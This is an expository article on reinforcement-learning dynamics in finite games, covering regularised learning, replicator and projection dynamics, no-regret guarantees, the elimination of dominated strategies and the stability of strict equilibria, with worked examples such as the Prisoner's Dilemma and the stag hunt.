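# Reinforcement-learning dynamics in games: convergence, cycling and stability

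## Games, cumulative payoffs and the learning rule

The theory of learning in games studies players who repeatedly face the same game and adjust their behaviour based on past payoffs. Its main question is whether this adjustment leads to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone, or to something else, such as an endless cycle. Learning models assume much less than classical game theory, which usually starts from players who know the game and reason their way to an equilibrium. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, consider players who do not know the rules and may not even know that they are in a game.

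Models of this kind are often called reinforcement learning. In *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014) call this a catch-all term for processes in which past payoffs shape future choice probabilities. Special cases of their own model, which takes two lines to state, had already appeared in evolutionary biology and in online optimisation, the study of repeated decisions in an unpredictable environment.

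### Games and their equilibria

A finite game has finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. The table shows a small coordination game that Viossat and Zapechelnyuk use in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012). The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
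| Row plays L | 1, √2 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays R | 0, 0 | √2, 1 |

Both players want to match, but Row would rather match on R and Column on L.

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one. If Column plays L with probability $q$, Row's expected payoff is $q$ from L and $\sqrt2(1-q)$ from R. In general, let $x_a$ be the probability that a player gives to action $a$, and $v_a(x)$ the expected payoff of that action against the other players' strategies. The player's expected payoff is the weighted average $\sum_a x_a v_a(x)$. The value of $v_a$ does not depend on the player's own probabilities.

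At a Nash equilibrium, every action that a player uses earns at least as much as any other action open to her. The coordination game has three equilibria. The two matching outcomes, (L, L) and (R, R), are strict equilibria because deviating alone reduces a player's payoff to zero. In the third, Row plays L with probability $1/(1+\sqrt2)$, about 0.41, and Column plays L with probability about 0.59. Each player is then indifferent between her two actions and earns about 0.59. This equilibrium is interior, meaning that every action has positive probability. It is not strict, because an indifferent player loses nothing by shifting her probabilities. For the same reason, no strict equilibrium in any game involves mixing.

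### The learning rule

In the model of Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, each player keeps a score for every action, the running total of what it has earned or would have earned against the others' actual play. She then picks the mixed strategy that maximises her expected score minus a regulariser $h$, a convex penalty on mixed strategies:

$$y_a(t) = y_a(0) + \int_0^t v_a(x(s))\,ds, \qquad x(t) = Q(y(t)),$$

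$$Q(y) = \arg\max_{x}\Big\{\sum_a x_a y_a - h(x)\Big\}.$$

The choice map $Q$ turns scores into a mixed strategy. The penalty must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves by at least some fixed amount everywhere. This guarantees that any scores have a single best mixed strategy, which changes continuously with the scores. Computer scientists call this regularised learning "follow the regularised leader".

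The continuous-time model idealises a process played in rounds. In each round, every player adds to each action's score an estimate of the payoff that action would have earned. A player who sees the others' actions can compute the estimate directly. If she sees only her own payoff, she can divide it by the probability with which she chose the action, so that rarely played actions get a larger credit when they are played. The differential equation describes the average drift of this noisy process.

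Without the regulariser, the player would put all probability on the action with the highest score. With two actions, her strategy would then depend only on the sign of the score difference, so when the scores were close, a tiny change in past payoffs could switch her from one pure strategy to the other. At an exact tie, all mixtures would be equally good.

This unregularised process is fictitious play, a much older model. Dividing all scores by the elapsed time preserves their ranking and turns each score into an average payoff. In a two-player game, this average equals the action's payoff against the opponent's average past strategy, so picking the highest score is an exact best response to that average strategy. The equivalence also holds with three or more players, provided that each player averages her opponents' joint play, including correlations, rather than averaging each opponent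 separately. For two players in continuous time, the players' average strategies follow the best-response dynamics up to a change of time scale.

The same division is instructive for regularised learning. If all scores start at zero, the player maximises

$$\text{average past payoff} - \tfrac{1}{t}\,h(x),$$

so the weight on the regulariser fades as time passes. The discrete version in *Nash without Numbers* (2026) has the same form, with weight $1/(t+1)$. It is tempting to conclude that regularised learning turns into fictitious play in the end, and where one action is better on average by a fixed margin it more or less does. But near an interior equilibrium the average payoffs are almost tied. The difference in *totals* can then stay small for ever, and the regulariser goes on deciding the mixture however faint its weight in the averaged problem.

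The two are also related through the learning rate, a number that multiplies the scores before they enter the choice map. Anagnostides, Patris and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization*, describe fictitious play as the extreme case in which this rate is arbitrarily large.

### Logit and projection choice maps

Two regularisers dominate the literature. The first is the negative of the Gibbs–Shannon entropy,

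$$h(x) = \sum_a x_a \log x_a, \qquad Q_a(y) = \frac{e^{y_a}}{\sum_b e^{y_b}}.$$

The negative-entropy regularizer is lowest at the uniform mixture and highest at the pure strategies. It leads to logit learning, in which choice probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the scores. In discrete rounds, logit learning becomes multiplicative weights: the player multiplies the probability of each action $a$ by $e^{\eta v_a}$, where $v_a$ is the action's payoff in that round and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

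The second is half the sum of squares,

$$h(x) = \tfrac12 \sum_a x_a^2, \qquad Q_a(y) = \max\{y_a + \mu,\, 0\},$$

where $\mu$ is the one number, common to all actions, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Maximising expected score minus this penalty amounts to finding the mixed strategy closest to the score vector in ordinary distance, hence the name projection learning.

Both maps depend only on differences between scores. With two actions, let $z$ be the first action's score minus the second's. Logit learning plays the first action with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and projection learning plays it with probability $(1+z)/2$, cut off at zero and one. At $z = 0.5$, the probability is 0.62 under logit learning and 0.75 under projection learning. At $z = 1$, projection learning plays the first action with certainty, while logit learning plays it with probability 0.73 and gives both actions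 positive probability at every finite $z$.

### From logit learning to the replicator dynamics

Under logit learning the scores can be eliminated altogether, leaving an equation in the mixed strategies alone. Take one player and write $Z = \sum_b e^{y_b}$ for the denominator of her choice map. Taking logarithms of $x_a = e^{y_a}/Z$ gives

$$\log x_a = y_a - \log Z.$$

Differentiating with respect to time,

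$$\frac{\dot x_a}{x_a} = \dot y_a - \frac{\dot Z}{Z}.$$

The last term is a weighted average of the rates at which the scores grow, since

$$\frac{\dot Z}{Z} = \sum_b \frac{e^{y_b}}{Z}\,\dot y_b = \sum_b x_b\, \dot y_b.$$

Scores grow at the rate of current payoffs, so $\dot y_a = v_a(x)$. Substituting,

$$\dot x_a = x_a\Big[v_a(x) - \sum_b x_b v_b(x)\Big].$$

These are the replicator dynamics, in which the probability of an action grows at a relative rate equal to the action's payoff minus the player's average payoff. Other learning rules lead to the same equation, including one in which players reinforce only the actions they take.

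### Projection dynamics and steepness

For projection learning the calculation works only piecewise. As long as the set of actions in use stays the same, each of them has $x_a = y_a + \mu$, so $\dot x_a = v_a(x) + \dot\mu$. The changes must sum to zero, which fixes $\dot\mu$. With $S$ for the set of actions in use and $|S|$ for their number, the result is

$$\dot x_a = v_a(x) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{b \in S} v_b(x) \quad \text{for } a \in S,$$

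while actions outside $S$ stay at zero. These are the projection dynamics, which Mertikopoulos and Sandholm trace to the economist Friedman. The average is now unweighted, and the factor $x_a$ has gone. That factor matters a good deal for rare actions. Suppose a player has two actions, paying 1 and 0, and gives the better one probability 0.01. Under the replicator dynamics that probability grows at a rate of about 0.01 per unit of time; under the projection dynamics it grows at 0.5.

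The underlying difference is whether the regulariser is steep, meaning that its slope becomes infinite at the edge of the strategy space, where some action's probability reaches zero. The entropy penalty is steep because the derivative of $x\log x$ tends to minus infinity as $x$ goes to zero. As an action's probability approaches zero, the marginal penalty for reducing it further eventually exceeds any finite score disadvantage, so every action always keeps some probability. The quadratic penalty has a finite slope at zero, which allows a player to drop an action entirely.

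A family of regularisers known as the Tsallis entropies makes the dividing line visible:

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{q(1-q)}\sum_a (x_a - x_a^q).$$

This gives the replicator dynamics in the limit $q \to 1$ and the projection dynamics at $q = 2$. The penalty is steep exactly when $q \le 1$.

With a steep regulariser, the mixed strategies follow an ordinary differential equation and stay in the interior of the strategy space. If the regulariser is not steep, play can reach the boundary in finite time, move along it, leave it, and repeat this indefinitely, with a kink in the path each time an action drops out or returns. When an action returns depends on its score, which keeps accumulating while the action is unused, so the strategies alone do not determine the timing. An action that did badly for a long time and now does well is not played again until its score has made up the deficit.

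Anagnostides and colleagues used this lag to construct a counterexample. Projection learning never decreases their infinitely differentiable objective, but after any amount of time some neglected direction still offers a substantial first-order gain. The construction needs an objective more irregular than any that arises in a finite game. They proved that projection learning does converge to a Nash equilibrium in finite potential games, where a single function gives every player's gain from a unilateral change.

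### The replicator equation in biology

Nobody was thinking of scores or regularisers when the replicator equation entered game theory. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, wanted a model of animal conflict in which successful behaviour spreads because its bearers have more offspring. They imagined a large population in which each individual uses one pure strategy for life and passes it on. Let $n_i$ be the number of individuals using strategy $i$, growing at rate $r_i$, and let $N$ be the size of the population. The share $s_i = n_i/N$ then changes according to

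$$\dot s_i = s_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average growth rate. If payoffs in the game set the growth rates, this is the replicator equation, with population shares in place of probabilities. The name came later, from Schuster and Sigmund, and Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, point out that the equation itself had appeared earlier in population genetics and in the study of chemical networks.

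Taylor and Jonker's 1978 paper aimed to provide a dynamic for the evolutionarily stable strategy, which Maynard Smith and Price had introduced in 1973. A population state is evolutionarily stable if any small group of invaders, whatever mixture it plays, does worse on average than the residents. Taylor and Jonker proved that, under a mild non-degeneracy condition, such a state is stable under the replicator equation, but that a state can be stable under the equation without being evolutionarily stable. In a three-strategy game with one adjustable payoff, they found equilibria where some invaders did better on average than the residents, yet the population still returned to equilibrium. The fitter invaders multiplied faster than the rest, which changed the mix of the invading group and made the population spiral back. They also found that a state that is stable in continuous time can be unstable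 in discrete generations, where each step can overshoot.

In Taylor and Jonker's biological model, a single population plays against itself, so the payoff to a strategy depends on that population's own composition. In the learning model, the payoff to each of a learner's strategies depends only on what the other players do. This difference affects stability. An interior equilibrium can attract all nearby states in a single population, whereas Mertikopoulos and Sandholm note that only strict equilibria can do so in the replicator dynamics for separate players.

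### What play can do in the long run

In the simplest case, play converges, meaning that the mixed strategies $x(t)$ approach a fixed profile. Under regularised learning, this limit must be a Nash equilibrium. If it were not, some action with positive probability in the limit would, from some time on, earn less than another by at least a fixed margin. The gap between their scores would grow without bound, and the choice map would push the worse action's probability to zero, a contradiction. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm proved this for both steep and non-steep regularisers.

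A weaker outcome is convergence of time averages, in which the average of the strategies played so far converges, although the current strategies may not. If play converges, its time average does too, but the average can also converge to a point that the strategies circle forever.

A state is Lyapunov stable if play stays as close to it as desired whenever it starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, nearby play converges to it. Every Lyapunov stable state is a Nash equilibrium, by much the same argument about growing score gaps. With steep regularisers, play can never start at a pure equilibrium because it lies on the boundary of the strategy space, so the definitions apply only to starting points that the choice map can produce.

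Play that does not converge may cycle. In some games it follows a closed loop, and which loop depends on the starting point. In others it approaches a limit cycle, an isolated loop that nearby paths approach over time. The two can be hard to tell apart. Taylor and Jonker argued that their three-strategy example must have a stable limit cycle for certain payoffs, but Hofbauer and Sigmund report a 1981 theorem that rules this out by showing that the replicator equation with three strategies has no isolated loops.

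A system is recurrent if almost every path comes back arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if it never repeats exactly. Except in trivial cases, recurrence rules out convergence, because a path that settles at a limit other than its starting point cannot keep returning close to where it started. Chaos is bounded motion that settles into no regular pattern and in which paths from nearly identical starting points drift apart. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, simulations show chaotic attractors in the replicator equation with as few as four strategies. In discrete rounds, a large learning rate can also cause chaos.

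### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

Computer scientists have mostly judged learning rules by a different standard. A player's regret is how much more she would have earned from the best fixed action in hindsight, and she has no regret if her average regret per unit of time vanishes or turns negative. Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that regularised learning meets this standard whatever the other players do. If scores start at zero, average regret at time $t$ is at most

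$$\frac{\max h - \min h}{t}.$$

For the proof, let $h^*(y)$ be the player's maximum expected score net of the penalty. As the scores grow, this value rises at the rate of her current expected payoff, because small adjustments to an optimal strategy have no first-order effect on it. It starts at $-\min h$, so her total payoff up to time $t$ equals $h^*(y(t)) + \min h$. Since $h^*$ is a maximum, it is at least the value of playing any single action $a$ with certainty, which is at least $y_a(t) - \max h$. Her total payoff therefore falls short of the best score by at most $\max h - \min h$. For logit learning with two actions, this bound is $\log 2$, about 0.69, however long play lasts. The guarantee is weaker in discrete rounds, where worst-case average regret shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ and the learning rate has to decrease over time.

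Fictitious play in discrete rounds has no such guarantee. In the coordination game, suppose Row starts with L and Column with R. Each then responds to the other's past play, and because the game is symmetric up to relabelling and $\sqrt2$ rules out ties, both always switch in the same round. They never coordinate and earn nothing, while the better fixed action would have earned at least 0.59 per round. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk proved that this failure does not occur in continuous time. Playing an action with positive regret reduces that action's regret. In continuous time the action remains a best response for a further instant, so the largest regret falls too. In discrete rounds, another action may have become the best response by the next move.

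When all players have no regret, the empirical distribution of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution $\pi$ over combinations of actions such that no player would do better on average by committing to one fixed action $b$ in advance:

$$\sum_{a} \pi(a)\, u_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_{a} \pi(a)\, u_i(b, a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and action } b.$$

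Here $a$ is a combination of actions, $a_{-i}$ is the other players' actions in $a$, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' choices are statistically independent.

A player's regret can vanish whether or not play converges. Suppose two players in the coordination game alternate forever between (L, L) and (R, R). Each earns about 1.21 per round, whereas the better fixed action would have earned about 0.71 against the same opponent, so neither has any regret even though play never settles. Their average strategies are not an equilibrium either, because each player uses L half the time and Row's best response to that is always to choose R. Players who stay at (R, R) also have no regret. The bound for regularised learning does not depend on the payoffs or the opponents' behaviour, so it holds both in games where play converges and in games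 where it does not. Mertikopoulos and colleagues make the same point about chaotic systems.

The set of coarse correlated equilibria also includes behaviour that no sensible player would choose. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk start from a game in which two players earn 1 for coordinating on A or on B, and give each action an inferior duplicate that pays slightly less whatever the opponent does. If the players coordinate on the duplicate of A half the time and on the duplicate of B the other half, they earn nearly 1, while a player who switched to always playing A or always playing B would earn only ½. The distribution is thus a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though every action in it is strictly worse than another. A bound on regret does not rule out this outcome, but regularised learners never end up there because each duplicate's score falls further and further behind the original's.

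## The Prisoner's Dilemma: how dominated strategies disappear

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. With the usual payoffs, Row's first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

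One strategy strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the opponents do. Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. If the opponent cooperates with probability $p$, the advantage is $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$. The score of defecting therefore pulls ahead of the score of cooperating at a rate between 1 and 2, however the opponent plays.

### The path from an even start

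Let $z$ be a player's score for defecting minus her score for cooperating, and suppose $z = 0$ at the start, so that she cooperates with probability ½. Since $z(t) \ge t$, a logit learner cooperates with probability

$$x_C(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{z(t)}} \le \frac{1}{1+e^{t}},$$

which is below 1% by $t = 5$. If both players use logit learning from an even start, the replicator equation becomes $\dot x_C = -x_C(1-x_C)(1+x_C)$, with the solution $x_C(t) = 1/\sqrt{1+3e^{2t}}$. This is somewhat lower than the bound, because an opponent who still cooperates makes defecting more profitable.

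A projection learner cooperates with probability $(1-z)/2$ until $z$ reaches 1, and never cooperates after that. If both players learn this way, $\dot z = 1 + (1-z)/2$, which gives $z(t) = 3(1-e^{-t/2})$, and cooperation ends at $t = 2\log 1.5$, about 0.81. It would end at $t = 1$ against a player who always defects and at $t = 0.5$ against one who always cooperates.

Initial scores that favor cooperating can delay its disappearance. Suppose both projection learners start with a score for cooperating that is 10 higher than their score for defecting. They cooperate with certainty for 4.5 units of time, while this lead shrinks to 1, and stop cooperating within another 1.4 units. In every case play ends at mutual defection, the game's only equilibrium, where each player earns 1 instead of the 3 they would earn if both cooperated.

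In this game, vanishing regret would be enough to rule out cooperation in the long run. Cooperating always yields at least 1 less than defecting, so a player's average probability of cooperating cannot exceed her average regret. The argument requires a single action that dominates all the others, so it does not apply to larger games such as the one with inferior duplicates. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that, in some congestion games, specially chosen no-regret rules approach a coarse correlated equilibrium at the rate $1/T$ over $T$ periods while every player uses a strictly dominated strategy in every period.

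### The general theorem

When one action $b$ dominates another action $a$, a short argument covers every regulariser. Suppose the player moved all the probability $x_a$ from $a$ to $b$. Her expected score would rise by $x_a(y_b - y_a)$, and her penalty would rise by at most $\max h - \min h$. Her current strategy is already optimal, so the move cannot pay, and once $b$ is ahead

$$x_a \le \frac{\max h - \min h}{y_b - y_a}.$$

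The denominator grows without bound, so $x_a$ tends to zero.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove a more general result that includes mixed strategies. A mixed strategy can be dominated even if none of its actions is. Suppose Row has three actions that earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2) against Column's two actions. Each of the first two is a best response to one of Column's actions, but an even mixture of them always earns 1.5, less than the third action's 2. A mixed strategy becomes extinct if the smallest probability the player gives to any of its actions tends to zero. In the example, Row may keep using the first action or the second, but she cannot keep giving both substantial probability at the same time.

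The proof measures how far a player's scores have moved away from a mixed strategy $p$. Let $h^*(y)$ be the highest expected score net of the penalty, as in the regret bound. The Fenchel coupling is

$$F(p,y) = h^*(y) - \Big[\sum_a p_a y_a - h(p)\Big],$$

the amount the player would give up, in score net of penalty, by playing $p$ instead of her optimal strategy $Q(y)$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q(y) = p$.

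Now suppose $p'$ earns at least $\delta > 0$ more than $p$ whatever the opponents do. In the difference $F(p,y) - F(p',y)$ the term $h^*(y)$ cancels, leaving

$$F(p,y) - F(p',y) = h(p) - h(p') + \sum_a (p'_a - p_a)\,y_a.$$

The right-hand side grows at a rate equal to the current payoff difference between $p'$ and $p$, which is at least $\delta$. Since $F(p',y)$ cannot be negative, $F(p,y)$ must grow to infinity. But $F(p,y)$ stays bounded along any sequence of scores for which the strategies $Q(y)$ approach a limit that gives positive probability to every action in $p$. No such limit can exist, so $p$ becomes extinct.

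For logit learning, the Fenchel coupling equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\sum_a p_a \log\frac{p_a}{x_a},$$

a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which earlier proofs for the replicator dynamics used. Other regularisers have their own counterpart, the Bregman divergence: the height of $h$ at $p$ above the tangent to $h$ drawn at the current strategy $x$. The coupling agrees with it whenever $x$ uses every action that $p$ uses.

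The Bregman divergence and the Fenchel coupling can differ when the regulariser is not steep. For projection learning, the Bregman divergence is half the squared distance between $p$ and the player's strategy $x$. If $p$ is certain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this divergence stays at 1 once the player has stopped cooperating, whereas the Fenchel coupling equals the score gap $z$ and keeps growing. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm work with scores, which lets them treat steep and non-steep regularisers in one proof.

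### Whose learning matters

The argument depends only on the player's own learning rule, so a regularised learner stops playing her dominated strategies even if her opponents use a different regulariser, choose at random or try to mislead her.

In iterated elimination, whether a player drops an action can also depend on what her opponents do. Suppose Row has the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, while Column earns 1 for choosing the same action as Row and 0 otherwise. Neither of Column's actions dominates the other at first. If Row uses logit learning from an even start, her probability of cooperating falls to ¼ or less by $t = \log 3$, about 1.1. From then on, Column's score for defecting minus her score for cooperating grows at a rate of at least ½. If Column is a regularised learner, she therefore stops cooperating as well, although she would learn to cooperate if Row cooperated for ever.

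The general proof repeats this step. Among the remaining strategies, the next dominated strategy earns less than the one that dominates it by some margin. Once the strategies removed in earlier rounds are rare enough, they can reduce this margin by at most half. The score gap between the two strategies therefore grows at a rate of at least half the original margin, and the dominated strategy dies out.

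The theorem doesn't bound how long the later rounds take, and in discrete time they can be very slow. *Uncoupled Bandit Learning towards Rationalizability* (2021) describes games in which score-based learning takes exponentially long to remove all iteratively dominated actions if the learning rate never increases. In these games, an action looks very profitable and builds up a large score before the round in which it becomes dominated. The player then keeps choosing it until later losses cancel that lead.

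### How the regulariser sets the speed

The bound $(\max h - \min h)/(y_b - y_a)$ is crude, and most regularisers do much better. Suppose the penalty is a sum of separate terms, $h(x) = \sum_a \theta(x_a)$. An action $a$ in use must then satisfy

$$\theta'(x_a) - \theta'(x_b) \le y_a - y_b$$

for every other action $b$, since otherwise the player would gain by shifting a little probability from $a$ to $b$. If $b$ dominates $a$ by at least $\delta$, the right-hand side falls at least as fast as $-\delta t$. The slope $\theta'(x_b)$ cannot exceed a fixed number, so $\theta'(x_a) \le c - \delta t$ for some constant $c$ that depends on the starting scores. How quickly $x_a$ must shrink depends on how steeply $\theta'$ falls near zero. For the quadratic penalty, $\theta'(x) = x$, and the bound hits zero in finite time. For the entropy penalty, $\theta'(x) = 1 + \log x$, and the bound decays like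 $e^{-\delta t}$.

The Tsallis regularisers connect these cases, from logit learning at $q = 1$ to projection learning at $q = 2$. They lead to the $q$-replicator dynamics,

$$\dot x_a = x_a^{2-q}\left[v_a(x) - \frac{\sum_b x_b^{2-q} v_b(x)}{\sum_b x_b^{2-q}}\right],$$

where the sums run over the actions in use. The smaller $q$ is, the more slowly the probability of a rare action changes. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Riemannian game dynamics*, obtain the same family by assuming that strategies move in the direction with the greatest payoff gain net of a cost of motion, $\tfrac12\sum_a \dot x_a^2/x_a^{2-q}$. A change in the use of one action then costs $2^{2-q}$ times as much as the same change in an action twice as common. For the projection dynamics the two cost the same.

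The table shows the family for a player who starts the Prisoner's Dilemma with equal scores and whose opponent always defects, so $z = t$.

| $q$ | Probability of cooperating at $t=1$ | At $t=10$ | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (projection) | 0 | 0 | zero from $t=1$ |
| 3/2 | 0.17 | 0 | zero from $t=2$ |
| 1 (logit) | 0.27 | 0.00005 | about $e^{-t}$ |
| 1/2 | 0.34 | 0.028 | about $4/t^2$ |
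| limit $q \to 0$ | 0.38 | 0.090 | about $1/t$ |

For $q$ between 0 and 1, extinction follows a power law with exponent $1/(1-q)$. The limit in the last row corresponds to the logarithmic barrier, $-\sum_a \log x_a$. This penalty is infinite at the edge of the strategy space, so it falls outside the definition of a regulariser, but Mertikopoulos and Sandholm report that their results hold for it too. They also point out that one can choose $\theta$ to produce a desired rate of extinction. The same rate functions govern convergence to strict equilibria. A higher learning rate multiplies $\delta$, which speeds up the process but does not turn a power law into an exponential.

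### Weakly dominated strategies

A strategy $p'$ weakly dominates $p$ if it never earns less than $p$ and sometimes earns more. The score gap between them grows only while the opponents play combinations of actions against which $p$ earns less than $p'$. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that $p$ becomes extinct, all of these combinations do, or both. If the opponents' total use of these combinations over all time is infinite, the score gap grows without bound and $p$ dies out. If the total is finite, the probabilities of these combinations must tend to zero, because they change at a bounded rate.

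A weakly dominated action can survive if Row's payoff from mutual defection is lowered from 1 to 0 and Column's payoffs stay the same. For Row, defecting now beats cooperating by 2 against a cooperator and ties with it against a defector. If both players use logit learning from an even start, Column cooperates at time $t$ with probability at most $1/(1+e^t)$, which integrates to $\log 2$ over all time. Row's score gap between defecting and cooperating therefore never exceeds $2\log 2$, and she goes on cooperating with probability at least $1/(1+e^{2\log 2}) = 1/5$. The gap stays bounded because it grows only when Column cooperates, and Column's probability of cooperating falls quickly.

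### Survival in the population version of projection

In population models based on the projection dynamics, a strictly dominated strategy can survive. Sandholm, Dokumacı and Lahkar (2008), in *The Projection Dynamic and the Replicator Dynamic*, study a version in which population shares move in the feasible direction closest to the vector of current payoffs. When every strategy is in use, this is the same equation as for projection learning, and a dominated strategy's share minus that of the strategy dominating it falls steadily. Under the replicator dynamics, the ratio of the two shares falls instead. Because no share ever reaches zero, the falling ratio drives the dominated strategy's share toward zero.

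Under the projection dynamics, however, shares do reach zero, and a dominated strategy can then recover. Sandholm and colleagues show this in a variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors where a win scores 2 and a loss scores −3, with a fourth strategy, Twin, that always scores 0.1 less than Scissors. As the population cycles, Twin disappears while Scissors still has a share of about 0.05. Scissors then falls to zero as well, which erases its lead over Twin. When conditions favour the two strategies again, Twin returns while the share of Scissors is still below 0.001. They prove that nearby paths join a closed loop on which Twin's share rises to about 0.36 and falls back to zero, once every 1.25 units of time. The proof combines exact solutions for each segment of the loop with numerical estimates of the turning points. Rounding errors do not accumulate from one cycle to the next, because all paths that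 reach a certain stretch of the boundary leave it at the same point.

Under score-based learning, by contrast, a strategy's losses accumulate even while it is unused. In this game, Twin's score falls behind that of Scissors by 0.1 per unit of time, whether or not the player uses either. Under projection learning, if Twin is in use, the probability of Scissors must exceed that of Twin by the full score gap, which is impossible once the gap reaches 1. A projection learner who starts with equal scores therefore never plays Twin after $t = 10$.

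## Coordination and potential games: convergence to strict equilibria and its speed

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who hunts the stag alone gets nothing.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
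| Row hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Column hunts stag with probability $q$, Row earns $4q$ from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is better when $q$ exceeds ¾. Joint stag and joint hare are both strict equilibria, because a hunter who deviates alone loses 1 at joint stag and 3 at joint hare. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability ¾ and earns 3. Neither action dominates the other, so the outcome of learning depends on where it starts.

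### The two basins of attraction

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which Row and Column hunt stag, and let $z_R$ and $z_C$ be each hunter's score for stag minus her score for hare. Then

$$\dot z_R = 4q-3, \qquad \dot z_C = 4p-3.$$

If both probabilities start above ¾, both score gaps grow forever and play converges to joint stag. If both start below ¾, play converges to joint hare. If one starts above and the other below, the hunters move in opposite directions at first, and the outcome depends on which hunter crosses ¾ first.

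Under logit learning a conserved quantity settles the question. Along every path,

$$\Big[\tfrac34\log p+\tfrac14\log(1-p)\Big]-\Big[\tfrac34\log q+\tfrac14\log(1-q)\Big]$$

stays constant. Apart from a constant, each bracket is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mixed equilibrium and that hunter's strategy. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, use the same kind of quantity to compute exact basins for a stag hunt whose payoffs give weights of ⅔ and ⅓.

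The boundary between the basins passes through the mixed equilibrium, where the quantity is zero, so it is the curve on which $p^3(1-p)=q^3(1-q)$ with $p$ and $q$ on opposite sides of ¾. If Row starts at ½, for example, play reaches joint stag only if Column starts above about 0.92. Integrating under the curve shows that a fraction $\frac14+\frac{3\pi}{16}$, or about 84%, of all starting points lead to joint hare, although both hunters would be better off with the stag. Paths that start exactly on the boundary converge to the mixed equilibrium, but any small push off the boundary sends them to one of the pure equilibria.

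Projection learning has the same equilibria as logit learning but different basins of attraction. While both probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, $p+q-\frac32$ moves away from zero exponentially, so the boundary between the basins is the line $p+q=\frac32$, and joint stag attracts only 12.5% of interior starting points. Starting from $p=0.55$ and $q=0.93$, two logit learners end up hunting stag, while two projection learners end up hunting hare.

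### Why strict equilibria attract nearby play

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove four statements that link learning to equilibrium in any finite game, for steep and non-steep regularisers alike.

1. If play can rest at a profile for ever, the profile is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, play that starts at a Nash equilibrium stays there, provided that the choice map can produce it.
2. If play converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium.
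3. Every Lyapunov stable profile is a Nash equilibrium.
4. Every strict equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

The argument about growing score gaps covers statements 2 and 3 and half of statement 1. The other half holds because, at an equilibrium, the scores of all the actions in use grow at the same rate and no other score grows faster, so the choice map keeps returning the same mixture. In the stag hunt, projection learners can rest at all three equilibria, but logit learners can rest only at the mixed one because they never give any action probability zero.

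The proof of statement 4 also works with score gaps. Let $a^*$ be a player's equilibrium action, and for every other action $b$ let $z_b = y_b - y_{a^*}$, so that

$$\dot z_b = v_b(x)-v_{a^*}(x).$$

At the equilibrium, the right-hand side is at most $-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the smallest loss any player could suffer by deviating. By continuity, it is below $-\delta/2$ at all profiles close enough to the equilibrium. While play stays in this neighbourhood, every gap falls at a rate of at least $\delta/2$.

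To show that play does stay there, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm use the Fenchel coupling between $a^*$ and the player's scores, which for a pure strategy becomes

$$h(a^*)+\max_x\Big\{\sum_{b\neq a^*}x_b z_b-h(x)\Big\}.$$

Each player's coupling depends only on the gaps and cannot rise while they all fall. It is small exactly when the player's strategy is close to $a^*$. We can therefore choose a threshold low enough that play is inside the neighbourhood whenever the sum of the players' couplings is below it. All the gaps fall inside the neighbourhood, so a path that starts below the threshold stays below it. The gaps therefore fall without limit, and the probability of every action other than $a^*$ tends to zero.

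In the stag hunt, the score gap grows at a rate close to 1 near joint stag and close to 3 near joint hare. For logit learners, the probability of the wrong action therefore shrinks roughly like $e^{-t}$ near joint stag and $e^{-3t}$ near joint hare. Projection learners reach either equilibrium in finite time.

### Testing a particular starting point

Asymptotic stability guarantees convergence from all points sufficiently close to an equilibrium, but it does not establish whether a given starting point is close enough. Hirota (2026), in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, gives a test for convergence to any strict equilibrium of a two-player game that uses only the payoffs and the starting point.

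For Row, let $X$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of her equilibrium action and that of its most likely alternative. Define $Y$ in the same way for Column. The payoffs give a lower bound $F(Y)$ on the growth rate of $X$ and a lower bound $G(X)$ on the growth rate of $Y$. Both bounds rise with their arguments. If $Y_0$ and $X_0$ are the points where they turn positive, play converges to the equilibrium whenever

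$$E=\int_{X_0}^{X}|G(s)|\,ds+\int_{Y_0}^{Y}|F(s)|\,ds>0.$$

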